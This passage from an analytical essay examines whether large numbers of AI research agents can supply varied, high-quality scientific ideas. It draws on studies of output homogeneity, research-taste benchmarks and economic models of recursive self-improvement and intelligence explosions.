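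If r is 0.35, as in the earlier calculation for a model judge, the judge's favourite human idea scores 0.88 on average and its favourite machine idea scores 0.35. Even if the machines had ten million independent ideas, the judge's choice from them would be slightly worse than its choice from 100 human ideas.

Large numbers of copies therefore help most where a test can replace the judge. OpenAI could use some 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem because a proof assistant can check proofs almost perfectly. In fields without such a test, copies may contribute more by trying out ideas than by coming up with them. If they could test all 100 human ideas thoroughly enough to raise r from 0.35 to nearly 1, the expected score of the chosen idea would rise from 0.88 to about 2.5.

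### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, based on what people had asked a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Those two come from the same developer, but models from DeepSeek and OpenAI also used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

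Jiang and colleagues report a baseline similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. This baseline is of little use for judging creativity, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the same data to find pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request in Jiang and colleagues' data, about 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

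Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to, which avoids embeddings. The answer was a river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. These shares are extreme, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team has a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer's team tried to collect a small one online, but gave up on it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

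A similarity of 0.8 between texts does not mean that ρ is 0.8 in the formula above. Proposals with nearly identical wording can differ in the one detail that makes the method work, and very different proposals can fail because of the same false belief. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to test several machine ideas on each of many problems, measure how often they succeed or fail together, and do the same with people's ideas.

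Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models can tell good answers from slightly less good ones. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models, including the reward models developers use in preference training. The scores agreed less well with the human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of the weaker agreement on similar answers is inevitable, because any two sets of ratings correlate less when the things being rated differ less. But choosing the best of 10,000 ideas usually means choosing between several that look about equally good, so a judge most needs to be accurate when answers are close in quality.

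### 219,655 research ideas

Findings about metaphors and mottos may not apply to science. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) analysed 219,655 machine-generated research ideas from 155 areas, such as pancreatic cancer, offshore wind power and heavy-ion physics. They used five language models and five procedures, each time providing five related papers and asking for a new research question and method. The simplest procedure asked for an idea in a single step. The others had models criticise and revise their ideas, discuss them in different roles or enter them in tournaments. All five procedures asked for novelty, and all but the simplest let the model search for more papers.

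Tang and Yang measured breadth by the average cosine distance between ideas in the same area. It was 0.554 for the machines' ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The machines' ideas were narrower in every field except mathematics.

The machines' ideas were also closer to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322 from the five papers' average embedding, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The gap appeared in all twelve fields, but part of it probably comes from the method. An idea that draws on all five papers tends to be close to their average, whereas a human paper only had to cite one of them, perhaps in passing. The machines' ideas also shared a format, which by itself makes texts more alike. A fairer experiment would give researchers the same five papers and the same form to fill in.

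Tang and Yang's other measures are harder to interpret:

- The machines' ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the following year's papers, while later human papers covered 36.5%. This measures how well ideas anticipate popular topics, so a brilliant idea that nobody else was pursuing would score badly.
- Human papers similar to the machines' ideas had a citation score of 0.387, compared with 0.492 for the later human papers. But Tang and Yang used the papers' own citations for the human figure and those of the nearest papers for the machines' figure. When they checked human papers against their neighbours in the same way, the correlation was only 0.155.
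- Only 10.5% of the machines' ideas asked a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. This suggests that machines rarely choose new problems, but Tang and Yang give no figure for people, and most human papers probably address existing questions too.

A difference of 7.5% in breadth is modest. If we assume, very roughly, that the machines' ideas also have 7.5% less independent variation in quality, then ρ is 0.075, and the best of 10,000 ideas still scores 2.70 when their average is 1 lower, compared with the people's 2.51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the narrowest of the five models, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. The same calculation gives it 2.62, which is also above the people's score.

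However, the starting papers supplied much of this variety. Tang and Yang used 11,520 different sets of papers, so each set produced only about 19 ideas. When many attempts start from the same place, as with Si's agent, 4,000 attempts may yield only about 200 different ideas. If the average is 1 lower, the best of 200 independent ideas would score only 1.75. Millions of copies may therefore be much better at covering a whole field, where each copy can read something different, than at solving one hard problem that all of them approach in the same way.

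### Ways to make the ideas more varied

Better prompts help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried six ways of asking for a metaphor. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to think of what most language models would write and do something else. Among the answers that could be sorted by idea, these two prompts reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, only rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The true increase might be larger, because many of the new answers didn't fit any category.

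Prompts that ask for novelty may also send every copy in the same new direction. One of Tang and Yang's systems, Agent Laboratory, prompted models to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were almost as far from the starting papers (0.382) as people's were, but they were also the most alike of any system's (a breadth of 0.541). Giving each copy a different instruction or different papers to read is more useful than telling them all to be original.

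Mixing models helps a little too. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, about a third of the way from the overall figure for machines to the figure for humans. Models from different companies may be similar because their developers train them on much of the same text, or on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention both explanations but have not tested either.

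Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models more recent than those Jiang and colleagues tested, and the average similarity between responses from the same model was still 0.805. The two studies used different requests, so this can't show whether models have improved slightly. GPT-5.4 was by far the most capable of the five models Tang and Yang tested, and it produced the narrowest range of ideas.

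Jiang and colleagues recommend changing how developers train models, so that variety doesn't depend on users choosing the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the *Hivemind* paper includes no evidence that this would work. The idea is still plausible, because preference training seems to cause some of the narrowing. To test it, developers could train several models on different parts of the scientific literature, with different people rating each model's answers. They could then give all the models the same open problems. If the models' ideas succeeded and failed more independently than those of copies of a single model, companies could build something closer to a community.

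### Duplicated work

Economists already have a way to represent researchers who get in each other's way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains an equation that many models of AI progress borrow from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is at most 1 and represents the "stepping-on-toes effect", where twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast. If λ is 0.25, progress is only about 3 times as fast.

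Once AI does all the research, L grows along with A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. With fixed computing power, dA/dt is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. So if copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, λ could fall below β, and the growth rate would decline over time instead of producing the explosion that Good predicted. But λ also depends on coordination, where software may have an advantage, since an agent can instantly pass on everything it has written down.

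Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the overall returns to research effort in three subfields of AI, where anything above 1 means accelerating progress. If the returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, the estimates rely on historical data, most of it from work done by people, so they don't measure what happens when a million researchers have the same hunches. Vinding adds that a million times as many agents would soon run into other limits, such as energy and hardware production.

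### Research taste in forecasts

Some forecasts also include the quality of researchers' decisions. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation by the AI Futures Project, this is represented as research taste. Better taste means getting more from each experiment, which has the same effect as having more computing power for experiments. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the speed of progress the model predicts after AI takes over all coding depends heavily on how quickly taste improves as AI advances.

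This could create a feedback loop in which AI systems with better taste build systems with even better taste. If improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before, the AI Futures Project calls the result a taste-only singularity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, chose settings in which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn instead used the rate they had measured on TasteVal since December 2025, one doubling every 4.6 points. This change raised the share of 10,000 simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

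Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that taste improves as fast in the huge experiments of leading companies as in TasteVal's small ones. It also assumes that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. If those parts improve more slowly, the 88% is an upper bound. They add that models have advanced on TasteVal by getting better at tuning and adapting known methods, and that progress may slow if further gains require novel ideas.

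The new doubling rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original value of about 8. TasteVal is a better basis for the setting than expert judgement alone, but it has not shown that the original value was wrong.

### Whether novel ideas will be the bottleneck

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition adds up two feedback effects, each measured as the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in something else:

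effect of past progress on new progress + (effect of AI capabilities on new progress × effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities) > 1

If the first effect is 0.5 and the two in brackets are 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 1.06 and progress accelerates. If AI can't supply original ideas and people can't supply them any faster, the 0.8 might fall to 0.4. The total would then be 0.78, and progress would slow down.

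Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that each additional point on the Epoch index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising lately. The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it is weak evidence about ideas. They list "lack of taste" as one reason why human labour could remain a bottleneck. They also discuss the possibility that AI will improve rapidly at some kinds of optimisation without being able to make every kind of algorithmic improvement.

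Jaffe and Sherburn added experimental taste to these calculations as a separate effect. They found that if AI does all the research, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and if experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, it would not sustain itself anywhere in the range. So a company that still had to pay many people for their ideas might see much less acceleration than one that didn't, even if its AI did everything else very well.

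Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about such bottlenecks. They cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an intelligence explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate. But they acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow progress.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Many said that AI lacked creativity. Two thought that producing ideas was easy and that the bottleneck was telling good ones from bad.

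One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. This problem is separate from copies being alike, but it lowers the score of their best idea in a similar way. If machines' ideas were independent but had only 71% of the spread of people's, and an average 1 lower, the best of 10,000 would again score 1.72. A professor saw no such obstacle and expected AI, given enough computing power, to search a huge space of design decisions and so automate what researchers do now. They may both be right if this kind of search can replace most research but can't find the rare idea that changes what researchers search for.

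The interviews are a rough guide to opinion in the field, because Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited, and one person developed the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before the sharp improvement on TasteVal. That improvement is a good reason to be more optimistic about machines' choice of experiments, but it gives little reason to change one's mind about groundbreaking ideas, since no TasteVal submission from a model or an expert contained an invention.
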